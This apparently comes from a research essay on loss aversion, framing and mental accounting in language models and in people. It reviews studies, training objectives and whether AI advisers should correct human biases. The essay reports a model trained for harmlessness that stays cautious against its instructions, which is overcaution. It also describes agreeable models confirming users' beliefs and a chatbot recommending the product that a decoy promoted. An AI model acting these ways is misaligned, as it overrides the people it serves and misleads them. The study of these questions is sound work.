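*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a later version of the work, added more informative tasks. In one, the model chooses among six options, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest pays 28 either way, and the riskiest pays 2 or 70. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest), training on all three values lowered Mistral's average choice from 4.05 to 2. None of these payoffs is a loss unless the model takes the guaranteed 28 as its reference point, so the training seems to have made the model more cautious in general. Showing loss aversion as well would require evidence that the training increased its caution more for bets that could lose money than for bets that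 could only win less.

The caution also reduced expected earnings in another task, which used the bet from Gneezy and Potters's experiment with the odds rounded to 33% and 67%. Each dollar staked earned about 16 cents on average. With $10 to invest, the starting model staked $5.65 and the copy trained on all three values staked $1.05. With $100, the starting model staked $58.75 and the copy staked nothing, so the copy's expected earnings were about $9 lower.

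The two versions of the study report different results for training on a single value. In the 2024 version, training on harmlessness or helpfulness alone changed the model's self-description to risk-neutral. In the 2025 version, which worded the question differently, every self-description from the trained models was risk-averse. The two versions also name different starting models but report identical scores for them on ethical questions before training, so it is hard to tell what else changed.

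### Caution that instructions didn't remove

Ouyang and colleagues then told the models either to love risk or to avoid it. Given $10 and the bet that earns 16 cents per dollar, the starting model staked $8.16 when told to love risk and $1.78 when told to avoid it. The copy trained on all three values staked nothing under either instruction. When that copy divided money between a share fund and government bonds, it put 3.92 out of 10 into shares when told to love risk and 3.61 when told to avoid it.

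The researchers conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution, but the model may just have become worse at following instructions. If it still understood them, it should have become more cautious when told to avoid risk, yet its answers on the share fund hardly changed in either direction. Its score on a sentiment recognition test also fell from 70% to 17%, a drop that didn't occur in the other models the researchers trained.

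Ouyang and colleagues also had the 2024 models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast was 0.124 for the starting model and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three values. Risk aversion doesn't explain this difference very well, because predicting a company's spending isn't a gamble. A habit of giving noncommittal answers would explain both the forecasts and the low stakes.

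The copy trained only on harmlessness followed its instructions, staking $9.00 when told to love risk, more than the starting model did, and $0.10 when told to avoid it. The evidence that a model can stay cautious despite instructions therefore comes from one heavily changed copy of one small model.

Some broader evidence suggests that this training makes models more cautious. The 2025 version repeats the training on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model, and estimates that a 10% rise in ethics scores lowers risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Each model answered up to 500 times after training, but the estimate rests on only five changes in ethics scores, one per model. In a survey of 50 existing models, the safer-ranked models also tended to be more cautious, but the safety ranking explained only about 9% of the variation in the two tasks with reported figures.

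### A training objective modeled on prospect theory

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models to imitate approved answers. Developers also train models on judgments of which answers are good. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which is modeled on prospect theory and named after the theory's creators. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, such as a user's thumbs up or down.

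For a prompt x and an answer y, the method compares the probability that the model in training (π_θ) gives the answer with the probability that a fixed earlier version (π_ref) gives it:

r = ln[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

If the answer has become twice as likely, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version overall. In theory it is the average of r over the answers the model would now give, though in practice the program uses a rough estimate. The value of an answer is then

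v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average of λ_y − v, where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U depending on the label. This makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

The curve gives the method diminishing sensitivity. Take a desirable answer with the usual β of 0.1, λ_D = 1 and z₀ = 0. As r goes from 0 to 10, v rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The next 10 units add 0.15 and the 10 after that add only 0.07. (These are large changes in probability, since r = 10 means that the answer has become about 22,000 times as likely, but long answers have very small probabilities to begin with.)

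The method has no loss aversion by default, because the weights on desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D and λ_U, both equal 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers the same total weight as undesirable ones or up to 50% more, though they suggest giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language. In one experiment they halved λ_D, so that undesirable answers counted twice as much as desirable ones. The model's score fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on school mathematics problems and from 52.6% to 30.5% on harder reasoning tasks.

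Even with a high λ_U, the method wouldn't quite reproduce prospect theory's value function, which applies λ to every outcome below the reference point. The method's weight depends on the label, so a desirable answer that has become less likely still gets λ_D.

The gains and losses in the formula are changes in the probability of text, and the value function describes how an imagined person judges the model's answers, not how the model values money. Suppose users approve of answers that accept a coin flip with a chance of winning $150 or losing $100. The method will then make the model accept such flips more often, and a higher λ_U would only push it harder away from answers users dislike, including those that refuse the flip.

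Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that two common methods, direct preference optimisation and PPO-Clip, belong to the same family of objectives. Yet most recent models weigh small gains and losses almost equally, which suggests that the shape of the objective is not enough to create loss aversion about money. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization remains in use. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

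Preference training can change how a model treats losses if the examples concern losses. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation to make models' loss-related parameters more economically rational. What raters approve of probably matters more than the formula used to train on their approval.

### Pairs with and without reasoning training

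Ge and colleagues found a gap between reasoning and conversational models, which could have many causes when the models come from different companies. They therefore compared three pairs of open models, where both models in a pair had the same family and size. The table gives each model's fitted decisiveness when the prompt stated the odds. The search allowed values from 0.01 (nearly random choices) to 1,000.

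| Conversational model → reasoning model | Decisiveness between gains | Decisiveness between losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct → Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct → Olmo-3-7B-Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

All three reasoning models were more decisive than the models they were paired with, and their choices came much closer to maximizing expected value. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

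The pairs don't show that reasoning training reduces loss aversion, because Ge and colleagues' gambles never combine a gain with a loss. As a stand-in for loss aversion, they use the ratio of the two decisiveness figures. This ratio is about 0.4 for the Qwen2.5 reasoning model and 1.4 for the Qwen3 one. For Olmo it is exactly 1, but only because both figures hit the upper limit. The ratios for the two conversational Qwen models are near zero because those models chose between losses almost at random.

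The Olmo pair is the most useful for finding the cause, because its developers released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Most of the difference between the conversational and reasoning versions was present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At that point, the conversational version had decisiveness values of 309 for gains and 130 for losses, compared with 1,000 and 509 for the reasoning version. Neither preference training nor later training with rewards for correct answers had a systematic effect.

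But the conversational Olmo began its fine-tuning from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so it had already trained on worked reasoning. Its later training seems to have made it less decisive, which a simple lack of mathematical training can't explain.

Another possibility is that a model chooses by expected value mainly when it writes out the calculation before answering. The reasoning version of Olmo does this by default, but the conversational version mostly doesn't. The prompts asked for the letter of the chosen option, either alone or with a brief explanation, so a model could easily choose before it had calculated anything. The coin-flip results of Tak and colleagues support this explanation. Several models reacted to losses in the wrong direction when reasoning was switched off, and switching it off doesn't change a model's training.

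Calculation helps a model only if it has learned to calculate well. The simplest way to separate the effect of that learning from the effect of calculating before answering would be to make the reasoning version of Olmo answer immediately and let the conversational version work at length before it chooses.

The benefits of mathematical training can also be narrow. When prompts listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's decisiveness fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses. The figures for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a larger and newer model, stayed above 500.

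### Predicting what people will do

A model that chooses more rationally should be worse at imitating people, at least where people aren't rational. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* with 120 pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained version of it, which they call "aligned".

The main data are 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality.

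For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer. The better model in a pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more closely with people's decisions. They excluded pairs in which either model gave the valid answers less than 80% of its probability on average, or in which both models' correlations were below 0.3.

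| Task | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

(In a matrix game, two players each choose one of two actions, and a table gives the payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example.)

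Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. They still won about five times as often as the aligned models when both models in a pair got the same prompt format. The aligned models did better in one-shot games and lotteries, which used separate sets of human data. The same reversal happened within the repeated games. In bargaining, aligned models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

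Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how people should act from how they do act. They argue that alignment moves a model towards behavior that raters approve of. This helps it predict people who behave roughly as theory recommends, but hurts once they start to retaliate, bluff and return favors. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theory solution in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

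Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people, whereas here it made them better at predicting choices between lotteries. Access to a history may partly explain the difference, since the models in the earlier study could see a participant's previous answers, and having a history favored base models in the games.

The lottery result provides little evidence about loss aversion because a correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If people choose the safer option in 50%, 60% and 70% of cases on three problems, a model that predicts 10%, 20% and 30% has a perfect correlation even though it greatly overestimates how often people gamble. The table also counts wins but not their size, so the aligned models' advantage on lotteries could be small.

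Expected-value maximisation can predict people's choices fairly well if the gambles are ordinary enough, as it did for the human choices that Zhu and colleagues used. Researchers designed the classic questions to find cases where people don't maximise expected value.

### The human-feedback conjecture

Bini and colleagues found that newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. They suggest this may be because advanced models rely more heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them to match what people like, but they don't test this conjecture. Newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and much else.

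Training on human feedback may strengthen the certainty effect. In *Instructed to Bias*, the effect rose from 0.24 in the second GPT-3 model, which Itzhak and colleagues describe as instruction-tuned, to 0.67 in the third, which they describe as also trained on human feedback. This is only one comparison between two commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

The Olmo checkpoints are evidence against the conjecture, because preference training barely changed how decisive the conversational version was. But the comparisons used in such training can come from other models instead of human raters, and the study's gambles couldn't have revealed loss aversion.

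A model that has only become more cautious will take the sure option in both of the 1979 questions. If training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty were the main influence on newer models, most of them should have done so. Three of the four leading models instead gambled under the loss wording, so something other than general caution must have affected them.

Most of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in the models' ages and in the tasks. Bini and colleagues tested older models, without reasoning training, on well-known questions. The better models of that period may have been better at recognising the questions and giving the familiar answers. The models that weigh gains and losses almost equally are newer and were tested on plain gambles that require a calculation. Human feedback could have made the older models more human-like, and later training and longer reasoning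 could then have hidden this effect on questions with a clear expected value.

The findings on prediction don't directly contradict the conjecture either. A model can give the majority's answer to six famous questions and still be bad at predicting how someone will respond to a bad offer in the fifth round of a negotiation.

Testing the conjecture would require training three copies of one instruction-tuned model, one on comparisons by human raters, one on the same comparisons with the preferred answer picked at random, and one on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Each copy would then be tested on coin flips with unfamiliar amounts and a newly written version of the 1979 pair, both with and without room to reason before answering. If Bini and colleagues are right, the copy trained on the raters' real preferences should change its choice between the two frames more often than the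 others. If its λ also rose on the coin flips, that would be good evidence that human feedback can teach a model loss aversion about money.

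## Whether loss aversion and mental accounting are mistakes

Whether it would be bad for a model to learn loss aversion from its raters depends partly on whether loss aversion is a mistake. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades in the case of people. Refusing a good bet costs money on average, but going to the theatre also costs money, and nobody calls that a mistake if the person enjoys the play. A critic who calls a habit a mistake has to show that it fails by standards the person accepts.

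### The same outcomes in other words

The usual starting point is invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, count two descriptions as describing the same problem if the chooser would agree on reflection that they do. Invariance is therefore compatible with any attitude to risk and any set of values. Theorists have given up other assumptions of expected utility, but Tversky and Kahneman note that all of them accept invariance.

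People choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, even when lives are at stake. In a study that Tversky helped to run, respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of every 100 patients, 90 survive surgery and 34 are alive five years later, while all 100 survive radiation but only 22 are alive after five years. When the results were given as numbers of survivors, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths. The wording influenced experienced physicians no less than it did clinic patients.

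Mental accounting can also violate invariance. A shop that charges more for paying by card can call the difference a card surcharge or a cash discount. The prices are the same either way, but customers mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount.

Responding to wording may be reasonable when it carries information. A doctor who talks about deaths, for example, may be hinting that the operation is dangerous. This can't explain much of the cancer result, because both groups had the full figures for both treatments. Tversky and Kahneman also showed some people both versions of a similar problem about an epidemic and discussed their answers with them. Many wanted to be consistent but also wanted to keep their conflicting answers. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion, which persists even after someone has measured the lines.

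But invariance can't show which of two conflicting answers is wrong. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates this with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who owned a mug put its value at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money put it at $3.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the gap looks irrational. The owners may have asked too much, the choosers may have valued the mug too little, or both.

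### Two reasonable choices that add up to a bad one

A person might shrug off an inconsistency that costs nothing. Tversky and Kahneman therefore looked for one that does, and asked 150 people to make these two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (84%) took the sure gain, and 87% gambled rather than accept the sure loss. The 73% who did both had a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way, but only 3% chose it. When people saw the combined results, everyone picked the better pair.

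Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). With real stakes of a few pounds, 28% of participants chose the worse pair, and with large imaginary stakes about 60% did. When the researchers listed the four possible combinations, the share choosing the worse pair fell to zero in the laboratory and 6% in a national survey.

They also prove that the trap doesn't depend on prospect theory. Suppose someone values a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing and a sure $40 equally. The $40 is $10 less than the flip's average of $50, and economists call that difference the risk premium. Now lower both results by $100, so that the flip loses $100 or nothing, and suppose the same person would pay up to $55 to avoid it. That is $5 more than the average loss of $50, so the premium is now $5. This person dislikes risk in both cases, as expected utility allows.

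They would take a sure $41 in place of the winning flip but refuse to pay $56 to cancel the losing one. Together, these choices leave them with either a $41 gain or a $59 loss. The opposite choices would have left them with either a $44 gain or a $56 loss.

The same construction works on anyone who judges choices one at a time, unless their risk premium stays the same when all the results rise or fall by the same amount. From the survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions separately, and that a typical person could be led to give up about $183 in a single pair of choices.

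This is a strong argument against narrow bracketing but a weaker one against loss aversion. A loss-averse person who added the two choices together before deciding would see that one pair has better outcomes at the same odds, and would choose it.

### Why caution about wealth can't explain small refusals

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that a person can't justify turning down a small favorable bet by saying that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. This defense fails for any utility function in which extra wealth matters less and less.

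Suppose a person who maximizes expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at any level of wealth. Then the next $11 are worth no more to them than the last $10, so each of the next 11 dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. They would also refuse the bet if they were $11 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least the same proportion with every further $11. After 20 steps, when they are $220 richer, a dollar is worth at most (10/11)²⁰, or about 15%, of what it was worth at the start. After 80 steps, when they are $880 richer, it is worth at most about one two-thousandth.

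This leads to an absurd conclusion about large bets. Let u be the average value of a dollar in the $11 just below the person's current wealth. However large the prize, its total value is at most

11u × (10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …) = 110u

Going down, each block of $11 is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the block above it. Losing $99, or nine blocks, therefore costs at least

11u × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸) ≈ 149u

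So the person must refuse an even chance of losing $99 or winning any sum at all, including a billion dollars. Rabin gives many examples of this kind:

| Even-odds bet the person always refuses | Even-odds bet they must then refuse |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or win $11 | lose $100 or win any amount |
| lose $100 or win $101 | lose $10,000 or win any amount |
| lose $100 or win $105 | lose $2,000 or win any amount |
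| lose $100 or win $110 | lose $1,000 or win any amount |
| lose $1,000 or win $1,250 | lose $6,000 or win any amount |

The word "always" is a strong assumption because it covers every level of wealth, but the result holds without it. If someone refuses to risk $100 to win $105 only while their lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 they must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

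Many people refuse bets like those on the left, but hardly anyone would refuse those on the right. People who turn down small favorable bets therefore aren't maximizing expected utility over their wealth. A critic can conclude that the refusals are mistakes, because the standard theory of rational choice gives no believable reason for them. A defender can answer that the theory leaves out something people care about. Rabin thinks loss aversion and the habit of judging each risk alone explain refusals of small bets much better, but this explanation doesn't justify the refusals.

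Samuelson's colleague refused a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but wanted to take a hundred of them. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing any money overall is about 1 in 2,300. Under expected utility, someone who refuses one such bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Rabin calls that advice crazy, and the colleague's attitude seems more sensible.

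### How bad losses feel

The simplest defense of loss aversion is that people care about how a loss feels. If losing $100 is more unpleasant than winning $100 is pleasant, a person who gives the loss more weight is only counting all of its effects. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues accept this reasoning in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), but object that people are wrong about how bad they will feel.

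In their main test, 51 students received $5 and learned that they would either win another $5 or lose $3 on a coin toss. In a separate group, 16 of 21 students had said they wouldn't risk $3 on such a toss. The students in the main test predicted that losing $3 would change their mood more than winning $5. Those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both right after the toss and ten minutes later. Those who won felt about as they had predicted.

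Some of the students had also predicted what they would be thinking. The losers mostly expected to dwell on their disappointment. Once they had lost, they more often thought about the $2 they still had.

That $2 is also a weakness of the experiment. The students could easily console themselves because they were losing only part of a gift they had received a few minutes earlier. Someone who has lost their rent money can't console themselves that way. Kermer and colleagues accept that large losses may hurt more than gains of the same size please, and argue only that people still expect those losses to hurt more than they do.

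Evidence from investors supports the same conclusion. *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion* reports a survey of clients of a large British bank between 2008 and 2010, when many had both large gains and large losses. The clients were twice as sensitive to losses as to gains when they rated returns they expected, but the effect shrank by more than half when they rated returns they had already experienced.

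If these results are right, many people have a λ that is higher than their own feelings about gains and losses justify, but the results don't show that λ should be 1. Measuring feelings after the bet is settled also misses the worry beforehand, which a person can avoid by refusing the bet.

Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that how happy people are after wins and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices are. This finding is harder to reconcile with the defense of loss aversion. If people weighed losses heavily because losses hurt them, those hurt most by losing should be the most reluctant to risk it.

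### How general loss aversion is

Some researchers doubt that people are generally loss averse. In a 2018 review, the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker concluded that the evidence doesn't show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. This is hard to reconcile with the recent meta-analysis that Marks and Vollberg cite, where the average λ is 1.96, but the two claims differ in scope. Researchers mostly estimate λ from choices between gambles. People also use loss aversion to explain behavior such as an owner's reluctance to sell a mug, which a simple preference for leaving things as they are could also explain.

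The size of λ also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Measurement-induced focusing and the magnitude of loss aversion*, Harinck, Van Beest and colleagues (2012) gave people coin-toss bets with one amount missing. Some people filled in the loss and others the gain, and how loss-averse they appeared depended on which amount they filled in.

Loss aversion can reverse. Mellers et al. (2021) found that losses hurt more than gains pleased when people started from a positive reference point, but gains had the stronger effect when they started from a negative one. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, report the same pattern in choices. People who feel good about their reference point are frequently loss-averse, while those who feel bad about it often care more about gains.

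That makes it hard to treat λ as a fixed taste. It fits better with the idea that people are responding to their feelings, since someone who is already miserable may have less to fear from another loss and more to hope for from a win. An average λ near 2 is compatible with this, but we can infer little from it about what a given person wants in a given situation.

### Expectations as the reference point

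Choices that depend on a reference point look arbitrary if anything can set that point, including the wording used to describe an outcome. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a more stable reference point, which is what the person recently expected to happen. Someone who expected a $500 bonus and gets $300 feels a loss of $200, even though they are richer.

In their theory, money matters in itself, and gains and losses relative to expectations matter on top of it. Take the coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, with λ = 2.25, no diminishing sensitivity, and equal weight on the money and on the gains and losses. For someone who expected no bet at all, it has a value of

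25 + ½ × 150 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5

where 25 is the average gain in money. Declining has a value of zero, so they decline.

Now take someone who has expected all week to make this bet. They compare each result with each of the results they thought possible. A quarter of the time they win when they might have lost, which is a gain of $250, and a quarter of the time it's the other way round:

25 + ¼ × 250 − ¼ × 2.25 × 250 ≈ −53

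Backing out would now mean giving up a hoped-for $150 as well as escaping a feared loss of $100:

½ × 100 − ½ × 2.25 × 150 ≈ −119

So they go ahead. The same person with the same tastes refuses the bet as a surprise and accepts it as a plan. Neither choice is inconsistent, because the two situations really do differ in what the person will feel. (Of the two plans, expecting not to bet and then not betting is the better one, at zero against −53.)

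This theory can justify loss aversion, but not framing effects. Someone who understands that the two versions of the 1979 pair offer the same money should expect the same thing from both, whether or not the text calls the difference a loss. But outsiders seldom know what a person expected, so they can use the theory to justify a great many choices after the fact.

Kőszegi and Rabin also use expectations to defend some narrow bracketing. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's account of the argument, a small loss today is bad news about what a person will be able to buy later, and that news is itself painful. Someone who learns the results of many bets on different days might reasonably care about each one, even if the total is nearly certain to be good. This defense doesn't apply to people who chose the worse of the two combined pairs, because they learned both results at once.

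### What people really prefer

If people's choices depend on irrelevant details, economists who advise governments and aim to give people what they want must decide which choices to trust.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose trusting only the choices that don't conflict. Under their criterion, a person is better off with x than with y if they never choose y when x is available. A student who behaved like both mug groups would ask $7.12 as an owner but accept anything over $3.12 as a chooser. This student would always prefer the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug. At $5 the choice would depend on ownership, so the criterion gives no ranking. To narrow such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices people made when they couldn't pay attention or process the information properly.

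Others go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen without the biases. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification, and give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to those answers, sets λ to 1, replaces the distorted probabilities with the real ones, and uses the corrected formula to choose. For a coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100, setting λ to 1 would change the value from about −24 to about +12 for someone with the 1992 parameters, so the doctor would accept a bet that the patient would have refused.

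That helps the patient only if λ is a bias. Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose wishes the person's psychology distorts, and that nobody has shown such an agent exists. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. If Joe had perfect knowledge, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control, he would know exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would help his health. He might still find that nothing settles which matters more, and then he could take whichever was in front without breaking any rule of reasoning.

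They accept that people make mistakes. If a household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing, they call that an error. Unlike the choice between cake and fruit, the choice of tariff has a factually correct answer, which is the cheapest one.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification does not need an inner agent. It can rest on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming anything about how the person reasons. This answers the complaint about psychology. It is less clear that an adviser could use structural rationality to decide what to do, because attitudes can usually be made to fit in more than one way. The student with the mug, for example, would be consistent at $3.12, at $7.12 or anywhere between.

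The dispute matters for retirement policy. Many German workers treat the normal retirement age as a reference point when they decide when to stop work. Reck and Seibold (2026) show that which effects a government should count when it changes that age depends on whether workers' attachment to it is a bias or a genuine preference. They find that a small increase in the age would raise welfare, while the welfare effect of paying people to retire later is ambiguous.

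### From framing effects to household budgets

Pure framing effects are the hardest of these habits to justify, because the people who show them usually agree that the two descriptions mean the same thing.

Letting sunk costs affect a decision is almost as clearly a mistake. Suppose a firm has spent $1,000 on a project, and finishing it would cost another $300 and bring in $200. Stopping leaves the firm $1,000 down and finishing leaves it $1,100 down. The $1,000 is gone either way, so it isn't a reason for either choice. Admitting the loss may be painful, but finishing leads to a larger loss, so the firm would be paying $100 to put off the pain. Managers sometimes have good reasons to finish, such as keeping a reputation for honoring promises, but those reasons concern the future and would be just as good if the first $1,000 had been a gift.

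The house-money effect is harder to judge. A gambler who has just won $30 may not have come to expect it yet, in which case, on Kőszegi and Rabin's view, losing it would hurt less than losing $30 of savings. But the people in Merkle and colleagues' experiment staked less once the experimenters had handed over their winnings, although this made them no richer. Unless being paid changed how much a loss would hurt, they were responding to how the money was labelled. Staking more out of winnings can be expensive in a casino, where every extra dollar staked loses money on average.

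Loss aversion is easier to defend when the person has a realistic idea of how a loss will feel. A λ of 2 is probably too cautious for most people when the bet is $10 and one of hundreds in a lifetime. A loss that would mean missing the rent has consequences well beyond a bad mood, and these justify avoiding it without any special theory.

Mental accounting is hardest to call a mistake when people set their own budgets. Suppose someone who allows $100 a month for eating out would spend $180 without the limit and regret the extra $80. The limit will sometimes rule out a dinner that was worth the price, but this person could easily be better off with the limit than without it.

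An experiment that Infante and colleagues describe shows why a person might want such a rule. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry. An adviser can't easily say whether the afternoon choice or the earlier one is the worker's true preference, but workers who set themselves a rule have decided that for themselves.

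A self-imposed budget might even explain some caution about small bets. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine suggest that people limit the cash they carry to keep a short-sighted side of themselves in check. Losing $50 is serious for someone with only $60 to spend that week, however much they have in the bank. Infante and colleagues doubt that the typical student in a laboratory experiment has deliberately set such a limit.

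This defense of budgets doesn't apply when there is no temptation to control. The drivers who switched to lower-octane petrol when prices rose had no obvious temptation that a strict petrol budget would help them resist.

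## Whether an AI agent should reproduce or correct these patterns

Whether an AI agent should accept small favorable bets depends on its job, even if turning them down is a mistake for most people. A researcher may use a model to simulate how people will behave. A person may ask it for advice or let it decide for them, and a company or pension fund may also let it decide.

Ross uses "economic alignment" to mean the part of AI alignment concerned with which human preferences we want models' decisions to include. Ross found models to be neither entirely human-like nor entirely like the rational agent of economic theory, so someone has to choose those preferences deliberately.

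It helps to distinguish a model's own bias from its client's preferences. A model that weighs gains and losses equally in its own choices could still act for someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (λ = 2.25), if it had that number and used it. To test this, an experimenter can give the model the same decision for two clients who differ only in how much they mind losing money. If the model makes the same cautious choice for both, the caution comes from the model rather than the client. One small model trained to be harmless, helpful and honest behaved this way, staking nothing whether the prompt told it to love risk or to avoid it.

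### Simulating people

There are few good objections to an AI agent reproducing human habits when it is simulating people. A government that wants to predict how shoppers will react to a card surcharge needs simulated shoppers who, like many real ones, object to a surcharge more than to losing a cash discount of the same size.

Models can be pushed towards human habits fairly easily. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) gave four models newly written financial scenarios and a short profile of an investor to play. The loss-aversion coefficient λ was between 1.12 and 1.90 when the profile described an analytical investor, and rose to 3.00 when it described one who finds losses particularly painful. The usual human figure of 2.25 therefore lies within the range that prompts can produce.

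Yee and Koh conclude that models are too rational by default, but a low λ may only show that the models followed the prompt, because the baseline profile describes someone who decides by expected value. A prompted model is also unlike the thermometer they compare it to, because its λ depends on what the researcher wrote in the profile. The method can fill a simulated market with investors whose λ is 2.25, but someone must first measure that number in people.

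Restricting harmful uses of a simulation makes more sense than making it less accurate by correcting its biases. The best argument for correction is that a lender could test loan offers on simulated customers to find the wording that best exploits their fear of losses. But a consumer group could use the same simulation to find out which offers mislead people. Researchers can run a version without the biases alongside the human-like one and use the difference to estimate how much of the behavior the biases cause.

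### Advising a person

An adviser leaves the decision to the client, so correcting a mistake takes away little of the client's freedom. Many people ask for advice because they don't trust their first reaction, and they gain nothing from an adviser that repeats it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes how this can get worse over time when an agreeable model confirms what a user already expects and the user never sees the evidence that would change their mind.

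However, the client has to be able to keep to the plan. Someone who puts all their savings into shares on good advice, then sells in a panic after a 30% fall, may end up poorer than if they had bought bonds. An adviser should allow for that reaction even if it considers the reaction an error.

To do so, it must predict how losses will feel, which models may not do well. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, the bias towards gains that models showed when rating single gambling results also appeared when two of them rated rises and falls in a share price. A client who asks only how a 10% fall would feel might therefore get too mild an answer. The bias again disappeared when the models could compare several outcomes, which suggests asking about gains and losses together. (The models gave ratings in the first person, so they might do better if asked to predict a particular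 client's feelings.)

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral research to policy, tested whether a chatbot's help reduces people's biases. Its study, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), covers 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States. Some had no AI help, some could consult a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had to message it before answering. The rest had to message a version that encouraged them to reflect and didn't give answers.

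In the sunk-cost question, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, then learned that the library was offering a better room for free. Half had paid the full $300 for the hotel, while the other half had paid a $30 deposit and would owe $270 on the day. Neither payment was refundable. Without AI help, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid in full. When people had to consult the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 16 points. The other two versions made no significant difference.

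Some of that 29-point gap reflects a difference in remaining cost rather than a sunk-cost effect. Keeping the hotel cost nothing more in one version and another $270 in the other, so someone who slightly preferred the hotel had good reason to keep it only in the first version. Completion rates also differed, at 94% without AI help and 70% when people had to use the ordinary chatbot, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

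The same chatbot made another bias worse. Half of the participants saw an extra magazine subscription that was clearly inferior to one of the others, a decoy meant to make the better one look attractive. The decoy had more influence on people who had to consult the chatbot. In BIT's user testing, the chatbot correctly explained what the decoy was for, then recommended the subscription that the decoy promoted.

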